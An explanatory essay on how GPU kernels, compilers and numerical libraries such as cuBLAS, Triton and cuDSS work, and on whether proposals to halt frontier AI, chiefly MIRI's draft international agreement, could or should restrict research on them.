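# GPU kernels, compilers and numerical libraries beyond machine learning, and whether research on them could be restricted for AI

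## What GPU kernels, compilers and numerical libraries do

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that applies the same operation to many pieces of data at once. Engineers designed the first GPUs to draw images, but the same kind of arithmetic suits many other tasks, and people now also use them to train AI models and to simulate molecules, climate and engineering structures. A program that runs on a GPU is called a *kernel*, and it usually does one job, such as multiplying two matrices. Most people who depend on kernels don't write their own. They use a *numerical library*, which is a collection of ready-made, tuned routines for standard mathematics, or a *compiler*, which translates code from a convenient language into instructions for the chip. The quality of this software determines how much work a given chip can do in a day, which is why it has come up in proposals to halt the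 development of the most advanced AI.

### From a program to the chip

vLLM is a commonly used open-source program that serves one large language model to many users. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues, 2025) describes how it runs a model. The user names a model and perhaps a few settings. Developers have written the model's simpler layers in PyTorch, a framework (a toolkit for building neural networks), and PyTorch's compiler turns those layers into kernels. Attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to the others, affects speed so much that vLLM usually calls a separate library for it instead of relying on the compiler. One such library, FlashAttention, has more than 70,000 lines of code.

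Many scientific programs do their matrix work by calling BLAS, a set of linear-algebra routines with standard names that such programs have shared for decades. One of them is MuST, a package that computes how electrons arrange themselves in metals and alloys. It dates from before GPUs and runs on ordinary processors. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *A Precision Emulation Approach to the GPU Acceleration* that two BLAS routines often take over 80% of the running time in MuST's large-scale method. They intercepted the BLAS calls while the program ran and sent them to a GPU, without changing or recompiling MuST.

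One of the libraries that handled those calls was cuBLAS, NVIDIA's version of BLAS. It is part of CUDA, the company's platform for general computing on its GPUs, which also includes a compiler and drivers. PyTorch and TensorFlow call cuBLAS too, as NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* explains. A chatbot and a metallurgy code can therefore use the same library.

Libraries only cover operations that somebody has already programmed. For anything new, a developer can write a kernel by hand or get help from a compiler. Triton, an open-source language based on Python, is a popular option between the two. Ringlein and colleagues give an eight-line example that adds two long lists of numbers. Each running copy of the kernel calculates which stretch of the lists to process, loads that stretch from both, adds them and stores the result. The code doesn't specify what individual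 threads do or which memory holds what, because the Triton compiler handles those details. Developers can adjust the length of the stretch, and they often use an automatic search that times many settings and keeps the fastest. XLA, another open-source compiler, works at a higher level. It takes a whole program of array operations, for example one written with the Python library JAX, and produces code for ordinary processors, GPUs or Google's own AI chips, called TPUs.

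### Inside a GPU

When an application launches a kernel, the GPU starts many threads, often millions, which all run the same code on different data. As NVIDIA's *Programming Model* explains, threads are grouped into blocks, and all the threads in a block run on the same *streaming multiprocessor*, one of the chip's many identical processing units. Each unit has a small, very fast memory that the threads in a block share. All the units also share a much larger, slower memory outside them. For the A100, an older data-centre chip, NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* lists 108 of these units and 80 gigabytes of the larger memory, which can deliver about 2 terabytes of data per second.

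Recent GPUs also contain *matrix units* (Tensor Cores, in NVIDIA's GPUs), circuits that multiply two small matrices, say 4 by 4, and add the product to a running total in one instruction. *Matrix Multiply Accelerators*, from NVIDIA's research arm NVlabs, reports that the H100 performs over 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second with them and roughly 200 trillion without. In NVIDIA's own matrix kernels, groups of 32 threads copy numbers from shared memory into registers, the storage right beside the arithmetic circuits, and then issue the matrix instruction, which is the last step in the path from the application.

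Arithmetic now takes so little energy that fetching the numbers from memory often takes more. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) lists 1,310 femtojoules for multiplying two 32-bit numbers, 350,000 for fetching 64 bits from the stacked memory that GPUs use, and 7,500 for a fetch from a small memory on the chip. Per 32 bits, the fetch from stacked memory takes more than 130 times as much energy as the multiplication. Much of the skill in writing kernels is therefore in fetching a number from stacked memory once and using it many times.

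### Multiplying two matrices

Matrix multiplication benefits from that craft more than almost anything else. Programmers call the standard routine GEMM, for general matrix multiplication. It computes C = αAB + βC, where A, B and C are matrices and α and β are numbers. When α = 1 and β = 0, the result is the product of A and B.

Suppose both matrices have n rows and n columns. Each entry of the product combines one row of A with one column of B, which takes n multiplications and about n additions. There are n² entries, so the whole product takes about 2n³ operations. Reading the two matrices and writing the result moves only 3n² numbers. For n = 8,192, that means 1.1 trillion operations on 201 million numbers, or about 5,500 operations for each number.

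A poorly written kernel loses this advantage. If it fetches both numbers from the large memory for every multiplication, it moves 2n³ numbers instead of 3n². At two bytes each, that is 2.2 terabytes for n = 8,192. An A100 would need about a second to move that much data, but only 3.5 milliseconds to do the arithmetic at the peak rate NVIDIA gives for the chip.

The remedy is to work in *tiles*, blocks of an array that a kernel loads, computes on and stores as a unit:

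1. The kernel divides C into square tiles, t entries on a side, and gives each tile to one block of threads.
2. The block loads one tile of A and one tile of B into fast memory, multiplies them and adds the result to a running total.
3. It moves one tile along the row of A and one tile down the column of B and repeats, until it has covered all n columns and rows.
4. It writes the finished tile of C to the large memory.

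Each number is now used in t multiplications every time it is fetched. One tile of C needs t rows of A and t columns of B, which is 2tn numbers. There are (n/t)² tiles, so the total traffic falls from 2n³ numbers to 2n³/t. With t = 128, it falls from 2.2 terabytes to 17 gigabytes, which the A100 can move in about 8 milliseconds, still longer than the arithmetic takes. A cache shared by all the processing units removes most of that difference, because tiles in the same row of C need the same rows of A.

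Choosing the tile size is fiddly because bigger tiles reuse data better, but there are fewer of them to spread over the chip. In NVIDIA's example, a matrix product with 2,304 rows and 1,536 columns makes exactly 108 tiles of 256 by 128, one for each unit of an A100. Adding eight columns increases the work by only half a per cent but brings the number of tiles to 117. The extra nine have to run in a second round, which roughly doubles the running time. Tuning a routine mostly means handling details like this, and cuBLAS contains many variants of the routine and a rule of thumb for choosing among them.

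A fully connected layer, the basic component of a neural network, is essentially a GEMM. Each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The weights form one matrix, and the inputs for a batch of examples form the other, with one column per example. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, processing 512 examples, multiplies a 4,096-by-1,024 matrix by a 1,024-by-512 one.

In quantum chemistry the matrix takes some finding. Coupled-cluster theory is an accurate and expensive method for computing how the electrons in a molecule influence one another. Its quantities are tables with four indices rather than two, and its costliest step has the form

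S(a,b,i,j) = ½ Σ V(a,b,c,d) · τ(c,d,i,j), summed over c and d.

Le, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting floating point emulation in tensor contractions in relativistic coupled cluster theory*, turn the whole expression into a matrix product by treating each pair of indices as one. The pair (a,b) numbers the rows, (i,j) numbers the columns, and the sum runs over (c,d). Their code reorders the tables to fit, calls a GEMM routine (the one in cuBLAS, in some of the runs), and reorders the answer. The indices a to d run over the molecule's empty orbitals, and i and j run over its filled ones. With 200 empty and 100 filled orbitals, a size the team timed, the code multiplies a 40,000-by-40,000 matrix by a 40,000-by-10,000 one. Most of the running time went into the multiplication rather than the reordering.

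However, the layer and the chemistry step do not run identical code in the library. The chemists call ZGEMM, the variant for double-precision complex numbers, while AI developers mostly use numbers with far fewer bits.

### Number formats and precision

A computer stores a number such as 2,894.19443 in a fixed number of bits. Some bits record the number's size (the exponent, as in scientific notation) and the rest record its leading digits. Precision is how many leading digits are stored. FP64, or double precision, has long been the default in science. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (Agullo, Anzt and colleagues, 2026) describes BF16, a format for AI, as 32-bit FP32 with the leading digits cut from 24 bits to 8. The table lists the main formats with NVIDIA's peak rates for its B200 chip, as given by Le and colleagues.

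| Format | Total bits | Bits for the leading digits | Peak on a B200, trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 (double precision) | 64 | 53 | 37 |
| FP32 (single precision) | 32 | 24 | 75 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 2,250 |
| FP8 | 8 | 3 or 4 | 4,500 |
| INT8 | 8 | whole numbers from −128 to 127 | 4,500 |

(A data sheet from NVIDIA quotes twice these rates for the 16-bit and 8-bit formats. It assumes matrices with many zeros, which the hardware can skip.)

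Liu and colleagues computed an energy of −2,894.19443 units per atom for an alloy of iron and nickel. Near that value, BF16 can represent only multiples of 16, so it would store −2,896. FP32 would be off by at most about 0.0001, and FP64 would be accurate to twelve decimal places. Chemists usually care about small differences between large energies, and rounding can erase those differences.

Rounding errors also build up over a long calculation. In BF16, 256 + 1 gives 256, because the next number the format can hold is 258. If you add up a thousand ones in BF16, one at a time, the total stops at 256. Tensor Cores multiply 16-bit numbers but avoid this problem by keeping the running total in FP32. Neural networks work despite the remaining rounding errors. Many simulations need more accuracy, and one way to get it is emulation, which combines many low-precision operations to produce a high-precision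 result.

### The roofline

The peak rates in the table apply only if data arrive fast enough. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, put the two limits into one formula:

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic, bandwidth × operations per byte)

Bandwidth here is the rate at which the large memory delivers data, and operations per byte is the number of arithmetic operations a kernel does for each byte it moves to or from that memory. The formula's graph slopes upward and then becomes flat, hence the name.

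NVIDIA's *DGX B200* page lists 64 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for eight B200 chips, or 8 per chip. At the BF16 peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second, that is about 281 operations per byte. A BF16 kernel that does fewer operations per byte is limited by memory bandwidth. The 8,192-by-8,192 product does 1.1 trillion operations on 403 million bytes, or about 2,730 per byte, so it is limited by arithmetic and takes at best about half a millisecond.

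When the same neural-network layer handles one example instead of 512, it uses each weight in only one multiplication. NVIDIA puts this case at 1 operation per byte, which limits a B200 to 8 trillion operations per second, less than 0.4% of its peak. Much scientific code is also limited by memory bandwidth. Williams and colleagues give 0.33 to 0.50 operations per byte for a *stencil*, a computation that updates each point of a grid from its neighbours, as programs for waves, fluids and weather do. At 0.50, a B200 could reach 4 trillion operations per second, against an FP64 peak of 37 trillion. Faster matrix units would not speed up such a program, but more bandwidth or a kernel that moves fewer bytes would.

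A kernel can run far below the upper limit set by the roofline. Ringlein and colleagues began with a plain attention kernel in Triton that reached 19.7% of the speed of the best existing one. By reorganising the work and tuning the settings, they raised this to 105.9% on the same chips. Nearly all of that fivefold gain closed the gap with the existing kernel, which the final version beat by about 6%.

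### Why anyone would restrict this work

Several proposals for slowing AI down would cap the computing power that developers may use to train a model. If the cap counts chips, faster kernels weaken it by letting developers do more computation on the same chips. If it counts arithmetic operations, a faster kernel doesn't raise the permitted total, but the training run finishes sooner or needs fewer chips. Only better training methods get a more capable model out of the same total. Because such advances can weaken a cap, some proposals also restrict research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have its members restrict research that contributes to frontier AI development, as narrowly as they can. Work on a faster GEMM, the matrix multiplication routine that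 chemists' programs also use, could well count as such a contribution.

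## Three positions on restricting this research

A faster matrix routine helps both chemists and AI companies, so anyone who wants to halt frontier AI has to decide whether to restrict work on such routines. Some would restrict it along with other research that makes AI more efficient. Others would restrict chips and large training runs but not research. A third possible position is to restrict AI research but exempt kernels, compilers and numerical libraries because they are general computing infrastructure. There are detailed proposals for both research restrictions and chip controls, several from the same small group of people. Almost no one has published a defence of the exemption, though the history of the software provides some evidence for it.

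### Restricting efficiency research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has made the fullest case for restricting research. MIRI believes that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking, would probably end in catastrophe if developers built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university lab has.

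These limits cover only computing power. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that AI progress depends mainly on computing power, algorithms and data, so if a halt limits only one of them, advances in the others can make up the difference. By MIRI's figures, the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 100 in a little over four years, and a run of 10²² operations would match one of today's 10²⁴ runs. People could then train models without approval that are as capable as those from the largest runs the agreement now allows. Eventually an ordinary home computer would be enough. The drafters doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

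Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate that MIRI cites, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2 on its own, which is nearly two years of average progress. The drafters worry that another such jump would come with little warning, and that an approach other than deep learning might need far less computing power. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", but accept that the restriction may have to be fairly broad within AI.

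MIRI's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* counts some kernel work, such as FlashAttention, as algorithmic progress. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations that went into two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and classes seven of them as efficiencies. These include FlashAttention, three methods for computing with 8-bit numbers, and warp specialization, a way of organising threads inside a kernel. Thirteen of the 36 only reduce the resources needed to do mathematically equivalent work.

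MIRI's threefold figure for yearly progress is based on the number of operations, which faster kernels hardly reduce, so the main evidence for restricting algorithmic research is not evidence about kernels.

A better argument for including them comes from the limit on hardware. Sixteen H100s can perform almost 16,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring would need two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations. Real programs run below full speed, and the job would take four years at half speed or eight at a quarter. For somebody evading the agreement, software that doubles the speed of a small cluster is as good as a second cluster. MIRI gives a similar reason for restricting the design of better AI chips, since a data centre full of efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide.

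### The two versions of Article VIII

MIRI has published two versions of the article that restricts research. The earlier is *Article VIII* of the treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on the book's website. The later is in the November 2025 agreement, which revises that treaty. The two versions differ most on the points that matter for kernels.

| | Website treaty | November 2025 agreement |
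|---|---|---|
| Efficiency research | Improvements to frontier methods that would raise "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use" | General-purpose training methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" |
| Research on a specific application | No exemption | Allowed and encouraged, if it doesn't advance general AI abilities |
| Consumer hardware | Covers training methods optimised for it | Covers training methods optimised to evade the limits on training |
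| Better AI chips | Covers their design | Covers their design |
| The two grades of restriction | Controlled and banned | Controlled and prohibited |

The website's wording could cover almost any advance in this field. It applies to "the methods used to create frontier models", which *Article II* of the same treaty defines with an open-ended list that includes architectures, optimizers, data curation and parallelism strategies (ways of splitting a training run across many chips). Kernels and compilers aren't listed, but they could still be covered. The definition leaves out methods that don't change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting, so a kernel that only helps to run finished models might be exempt, even though the article covers the efficiency of "use". Few kernels would be exempt for this reason, because training and running a model rely on many of the same matrix routines.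 The line about consumer hardware could also apply to a developer who tunes training kernels for gaming cards.

The November wording is much narrower. It wouldn't cover a GEMM that runs 5% faster, because that isn't a dramatic reduction in computational resources. FlashAttention is harder to place. Its third version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as its second, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods. But attention is only part of the work of training a model. Somebody would have to decide whether that speedup is dramatic, and whether "computational resources" means operations, which faster kernels barely reduce, or chips and hours.

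MIRI's own notes on the November version suggest a broader reading. They call for a prohibition covering "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", with no requirement that the gain be large, so the 5% improvement would count.

The permission for applied research protects work on particular subjects, such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, so it doesn't settle whether research on general numerical libraries could be restricted. A chemist who calls a faster ZGEMM is clearly protected. The engineer who wrote it wasn't working on a particular application, and the routine benefits anyone who calls it. Under the November text, the engineer's position depends only on whether the routine counts as a training method and how much it saves.

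The words kernel, compiler and numerical library appear in neither version of Article VIII. Number formats don't appear there either, although Article VII of the November agreement would allow limits on the numerical precision at which monitored chips operate. So officials would have to decide case by case. That job would go to the Research Controls division of the Coalition Technical Body, the organisation that would run the agreement from day to day. Every member country would send a representative to the division. (The website treaty gives the same task to a division of a more centralised agency, the ISIA.)

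The division would sort restricted research into two grades, *controlled* and *prohibited*. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and make it available for review. They would have to prevent prohibited research, and could not fund, teach, publish or host it. A team could keep working on a controlled compiler under supervision, but a prohibited compiler could not be hosted in a public code repository.

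The division could also change the boundaries. In an emergency, the technical body's Director-General could change them immediately for thirty days. Keeping the change longer would require approval from an Executive Council on which the United States and China each hold a veto. A compiler team might learn at short notice that its work had become restricted. The agreement's whitelist could also affect unrestricted work. Training runs above 10²² operations could use only approved techniques, and inspectors would read the code to check. The agreement defines the whitelist only as a list of approved AI methods and techniques, so it is unclear whether a new attention kernel would need to be on it.

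When a reader asked online what category of research could work in practice, one of the drafters replied that the team had no good answers about the details of Article VIII and might spend a couple of months on the problem. Scher later catalogued 28 ways to verify research restrictions but said that choosing which research to restrict was outside the paper's scope.

### Exempting shared software

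Nobody seems to have argued in print that governments should restrict AI research but exempt kernels, compilers and numerical libraries. In the closest case, supporters of RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, have opposed American calls to restrict work on it. In the debate about halting AI, Scher warns that even well-meaning governments could implement restrictions badly and damage research they never meant to restrict. Scher is arguing for careful drafting and doesn't propose exempting any kind of software.

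The best evidence for an exemption is probably the history of warp specialization. A warp is a group of 32 threads that run together on an NVIDIA GPU. In an ordinary kernel, all the warps do the same job. In a specialized one, some can fetch data while others do arithmetic, so the arithmetic circuits spend less time idle. Bauer, Treichler and Aiken used the technique in 2014 in Singe. *KinetiX* (2024), a paper about generating fast code for chemical kinetics, describes Singe as a compiler for combustion chemistry. A decade later the Chinese company DeepSeek used warp specialization in DeepSeek-V3, and for that reason Barnett's list of innovations behind frontier AI includes the Singe paper, which is about simulating flames.

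*Tawa* (2025) generalizes the technique further with a compiler that takes an ordinary Triton program and divides its work among groups of warps without hints from the programmer. The compiler's developers have contributed the code to Triton itself. An official reviewing that contribution under Article VIII would be looking at a tool that speeds up whatever people write in Triton.

A rule that stopped Singe in 2014 would probably also have stopped a lot of computational chemistry. A limit on computing power would not have affected Singe. Barnett estimates that the research used hardware capable of about 4.5 trillion operations per second, less than half a per cent of what one H100 can do.

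Still, this is one example, and it shows only where a technique came from. FlashAttention came out of work on transformers and speeds up an operation that combustion simulations don't use. A general exemption for kernels would protect it as well as Singe. Defenders of the exemption would have to either accept that or separate general routines, such as GEMM, from routines written for neural networks, which would mean drawing the same sort of line as MIRI in a different place.

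Another argument for an exemption is that a chip's peak rate of arithmetic limits the gains from better kernels. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* gives 740 trillion operations per second for the third version of FlashAttention on an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The chip's peak is 989 trillion, so further tuning could make that kernel at most about a third faster. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on the gains from better training methods. According to the survey, FlashAttention's speed also depends on features of particular chips, and the third version's gains from 8-bit arithmetic aren't available on the A100 generation or older. If an agreement also froze chip design, kernel writers would be tuning code for the same few chips, with less left to gain each year.

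This argument is weaker for research on number formats, because using smaller numbers raises the chip's peak speed. In 8-bit arithmetic, the same FlashAttention version reaches nearly 1,200 trillion operations per second. The argument is also weaker for kernels that run far below the peak. A fivefold gain like the one Ringlein and colleagues achieved would matter a great deal to someone trying to conceal what they are doing with 16 chips.

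MIRI cites a case in which a government did restrict general computing research. Until 1996, the United States used its arms-export rules to hold back private work on cryptography, and over the decades its agencies have placed hundreds of secrecy orders on related patents. MIRI presents this as a precedent but notes that precedents show only that a measure is feasible, not that it works. An advocate of exemption could use the same history, because cryptography now protects ordinary payments and messages, and a government that had kept it as a military technology would have given up most of that benefit.

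An exemption would have two fairly clear drawbacks. Companies would have a strong incentive to describe their efficiency research as work on libraries and compilers, and public research would keep improving the tools that help a small hidden cluster.

### Controlling chips and training runs instead

Making a chip takes a great deal of special equipment, whereas writing a kernel to run on it takes none. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts its output at about 60 machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, and argues that strict oversight of such a company could lock down the whole supply chain. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website notes that the largest AI data centres, which hold hundreds of thousands of the finished chips, use as much power as a small city and are visible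 to satellites. Even MIRI, which also wants research restrictions, treats hardware as the main means of control because software is much harder to monitor.

Researchers who study how countries could check on each other have reached similar conclusions about what to check. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a briefing on the science, calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, because even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of verification for rules on large-scale development and deployment. One scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, would have countries install purpose-built hardware in data centres and set up a jointly verified facility to run checks without exposing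 private data. Rules of this kind would not require officials to decide whether work on a compiler counts as AI research.

Some authors think that hardware controls might be enough without any limits on research. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. They expected the world's AI computing power to grow tenfold within two years and a hundredfold by 2030, and they thought near-term progress would depend on that growth. In their view, restricting algorithmic research would help but might not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades. All three work at MIRI, and a few months later they helped write the agreement that does restrict research, so they evidently don't see the two approaches as opposed.

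Their claim is hard to reconcile with MIRI's threefold yearly gain. Ten years at that pace would cut the operations required by a factor of nearly 60,000, so a fixed stock of chips could do far more. A moratorium could work for decades only if algorithmic progress also slowed once computing power stopped growing.

There is some reason to expect limits on computing power to slow algorithmic progress. Barnett found that the number of operations used to develop new methods grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding methods that needed almost none. Scher cites research by Gundlach and colleagues in which several of the most important innovations gave different benefits at small and large scales, so researchers need big experiments to judge them. But Barnett also found that about half of the 36 innovations he studied could have appeared even if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. He concludes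 that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His figures come from published experiments and omit failed attempts and later tests at scale, so the true requirements may have been higher, though researchers short of chips would probably learn to use fewer.

Kernel work is among the items on his list that need the least computing power. The original FlashAttention paper used hardware equivalent to fewer than three H100s. Kernel work is as likely as any AI research to continue under tight limits on computing power.

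That also applies to a milder plan in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post proposes slowing algorithmic progress by limiting the computing power AI companies can use for their own research and development. Each company would face a hard cap, a tax that rises as it approaches the cap, and a separate cap on individual training runs as a backstop. The plan would not ban any research topic. The research cap would hardly affect kernel engineers directly, and a company that had reached it would have a stronger motive to employ them, at least if the cap counted chips or hours of use rather than operations.

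Recent work has found weaknesses in restricting computing power alone. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a cap on computing power would not pause AI even if governments set it below current practice, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. Another weakness is distributed training, which spreads one training run over many separate sites. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent workshop papers reports Robi Rahman's finding that developers could pass 10²⁶ operations, the highest threshold now in any regulation, with less than $4 billion of hardware split into units too small to trigger monitoring. Rahman's remedies include tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers, and they don't require a ban on faster kernels.

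Restrictions on AI would affect scientific computing even if they left this research alone. The November agreement gives "every supercomputer" as an example of a cluster that would need monitoring. MIRI maintains that limits on AI training would not restrict physics simulation or image rendering. That may be right, but the people running those programs would still have to show inspectors what their machines were doing. A moratorium on new chips would affect them more. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website estimates from NVIDIA's revenue that AI accounts for the vast majority of what these chips do, so scientists are a small group of users. But they would lose their supply of faster machines along with everyone else, and better kernels would be one of the few ways left to speed up a simulation.

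### Four questions that divide the positions

The effects of a restriction depend largely on how much of this software AI shares with other fields. If chemists and AI companies need the same improvements, a restriction would deprive chemists of valuable work, and an exemption for chemistry would also benefit AI. If they need different ones, such as double-precision routines for chemistry and 8-bit routines for AI, governments could restrict AI's share with little harm to other fields. Separating the two would require a rule that an official could apply to a new compiler, and it is unclear whether anyone can write one. MIRI's agreement needs such a rule, as would any exemption that excluded FlashAttention, but chip controls do not.

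Governments would also have to enforce a restriction against people who may need only a handful of chips to develop a new kernel. If inspectors can't find these people, the restriction would mostly slow down the companies and universities that obey it. Governments would first have to agree to it, too. The United States and China would each be limiting research that their own chip makers, weapons laboratories and weather services use, in exchange for a promise that the other was doing the same.

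## What science takes from the vendors' numerical libraries, and who controls them

NVIDIA divides its numerical libraries roughly by branch of mathematics, so it is fairly easy to check which scientists use each one and whether AI developers use it too. The overlap varies a lot. Almost everyone multiplies dense matrices, but engineers also spend a great deal of computing time solving huge systems of equations whose coefficients are mostly zero, and training a language model involves hardly any of that.

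### Dense matrices, Fourier transforms and sparse matrices

cuBLAS handles dense matrices, in which most entries are not zero, and GEMM is its most important routine. In *Faster Scientific Simulations with New FP64 Algorithms in NVIDIA cuBLAS*, NVIDIA (2026) states that many simulations in chemistry and materials science spend most of their running time on high-precision GEMM. NVIDIA was promoting a faster GEMM at the time, but Liu and colleagues found much the same in the alloy program MuST. (cuBLAS can now also emulate double-precision multiplication with low-precision operations.)

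cuSOLVER solves systems of equations and finds eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of a matrix A is a number λ for which Ax = λx, where x is some vector other than zero. Eigenvalues give the natural frequencies of a bridge and the energy levels of a molecule. NVIDIA's *cuSOLVER* page names fluid dynamics, computational chemistry, computer vision and linear optimization as its applications.

cuFFT computes Fourier transforms, which split a signal into waves of different frequencies. For N samples x(0) to x(N − 1), the transform is

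X(k) = Σ x(j) · e^(−2πijk/N), summed over j from 0 to N − 1.

Computing this directly for every k takes about N² multiplications. The fast Fourier transform, or FFT, reuses partial sums and takes only about N log₂ N. For a million samples, that is about 20 million multiplications instead of a trillion. Physicists use the transform because differentiating a wave only multiplies it by a number, which turns many differential equations into ordinary arithmetic.

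An FFT does little arithmetic for the amount of data it moves. The usual estimate for a transform of N complex numbers is 5N log₂ N operations. For a million double-precision complex numbers, that is about 3 operations per byte moved, even if the kernel reads and writes each number only once. At that ratio, a B200's memory bandwidth allows at most 25 trillion operations per second, which is below the chip's double-precision peak, so bandwidth limits an FFT as it does a stencil.

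cuSPARSE works with sparse matrices, in which nearly all entries are zero. Suppose an engineer wants the temperature at each point of a grid 100 points wide, deep and high. There are a million unknowns, so the matrix of coefficients has a trillion entries and would fill 8 terabytes in double precision. But each temperature depends directly only on its six neighbours, so at most 7 million entries are non-zero. Stored with their positions, they take up less than 100 megabytes.

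Multiplying such a matrix by a vector takes two operations for each non-zero entry, and the chip must fetch about 12 bytes to do them. By the roofline formula, a B200 would reach 1.3 trillion operations per second, or under 4% of its double-precision peak. Li and Liu (2026), in *Parallel Sparse and Data-Sparse Factorization-Based Linear Solvers*, similarly put typical sparse algorithms at about 4% of peak on Perlmutter, a supercomputer in California.

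### Solving sparse equations directly

There are two main ways to solve a sparse system Ax = b, where b holds the known values and x the unknown ones. An iterative solver starts from a guess and repeatedly improves it, mostly by multiplying the matrix by a vector. A direct solver uses the elimination method taught in school, which uses one equation to remove an unknown from the others, then repeats. Direct solvers need more memory but are reliable on difficult problems, where an iterative solver may take very many steps or fail to reach an answer.

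The difficulty is *fill-in*, the appearance of new non-zero entries during elimination. Suppose a system has 1,000 equations, with the first unknown appearing in all of them and each other unknown appearing only in its own equation and the first one. Its matrix has about 3,000 non-zero entries. If the solver eliminates the first unknown first, every remaining equation gains every remaining unknown, and the matrix fills to about a million non-zero entries. If the solver eliminates that unknown last, it creates no new ones.

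cuDSS, NVIDIA's direct sparse solver, therefore works in three phases:

1. *Analysis.* The solver looks for an order of elimination that causes little fill-in, and works out where the new entries will appear. This depends only on the positions of the non-zero entries, not on their values.
2. *Factorization.* It performs the elimination and records it as two triangular matrices, L and U, whose product is the reordered matrix A.
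3. *Solve.* It finds y from Ly = b and then x from Ux = y. Each of these is easy because every row brings in only one new unknown.

*Factorization of a single sparse matrix*, by exanauts, explains that a program can repeat the later phases without a new analysis as long as the non-zero entries stay in the same places. This suits a simulation of a bending beam, where the stiffness values change at each step but the connections between parts do not.

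Much of the factorization is GEMM again. Li and Liu describe how solvers group neighbouring rows and columns with the same pattern of non-zero entries into dense blocks, so that an ordinary BLAS library can multiply them. The blocks are usually small, so the solver runs well below the chip's peak speed and has to work on many blocks at once. The solve phase is harder to speed up because it does little arithmetic and many of the unknowns can't be computed until earlier ones are known.

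In November 2026 NVIDIA released cuDSS 1.0, a library of direct sparse solvers whose applications it says include structural analysis, circuit simulation, fluid dynamics, electromagnetics, robotics and power grids. *Accelerating Direct Sparse Solvers for Computational Engineering with NVIDIA cuDSS 1.0* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports the company's own comparison with MKL, Intel's numerical library for ordinary processors. On matrices from semiconductor and mechanical engineering, cuDSS on a B200 was on average 2.5 times as fast as MKL on a Xeon Platinum 8570 in analysis, 5.9 times as fast in factorization and 151 times as fast in the solve phase.

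The 151-fold speedup overstates the overall gain because it applies only to the solve phase. If the three phases took 30, 60 and 10 seconds with MKL, cuDSS would need 12, 10 and less than a tenth of a second. The whole job would run 4.5 times as fast, and analysis would take more than half of the remaining time. The comparison also measures the chip and the software together. A B200 has roughly 20 times the memory bandwidth of that Xeon, and bandwidth normally limits the solve phase. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from MKL running this phase slowly.

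Outside tests of cuDSS, all published before version 1.0, show that its usefulness depends on the problem. *CUTh-Solver* (2026), a paper on simulating heat in stacked chips, reports that cuDSS ran out of memory on smaller problems than iterative solvers did. For a single set of known values, its analysis and factorization took so long that an iterative solver on a CPU was faster. When the same matrix is solved for many sets of values, cuDSS can reuse the analysis and factorization, and the paper still recommends direct solvers for that case.

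*A GPU Interior-Point Solver with Macro-Element Condensation for Equilibrium-Based Plasticity* (2026) describes a program better suited to a direct solver than an iterative one. The program computes how structures deform permanently under load, and its equations become steadily harder for iterative methods as it approaches the answer. It uses cuDSS to factorize a new matrix at every step. Memory for the fill-in is the main limit, so the developers first shrank the system of equations.

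Outsiders have also beaten the library on particular tasks. *GPU-Accelerated Cholesky Factorization of Block Tridiagonal Matrices* (2026) reports a solver about twice as fast as cuDSS on matrices whose non-zero blocks lie along three diagonals. *Fast Sparse Matrix Permutation for Mesh-Based Direct Solvers* (2026) presents an ordering method for the triangle meshes common in computer graphics. Adding it to cuDSS 0.7.1 made that library 3.5 times as fast on average. NVIDIA has since sped up part of cuDSS's analysis step, so the gain might be smaller now.

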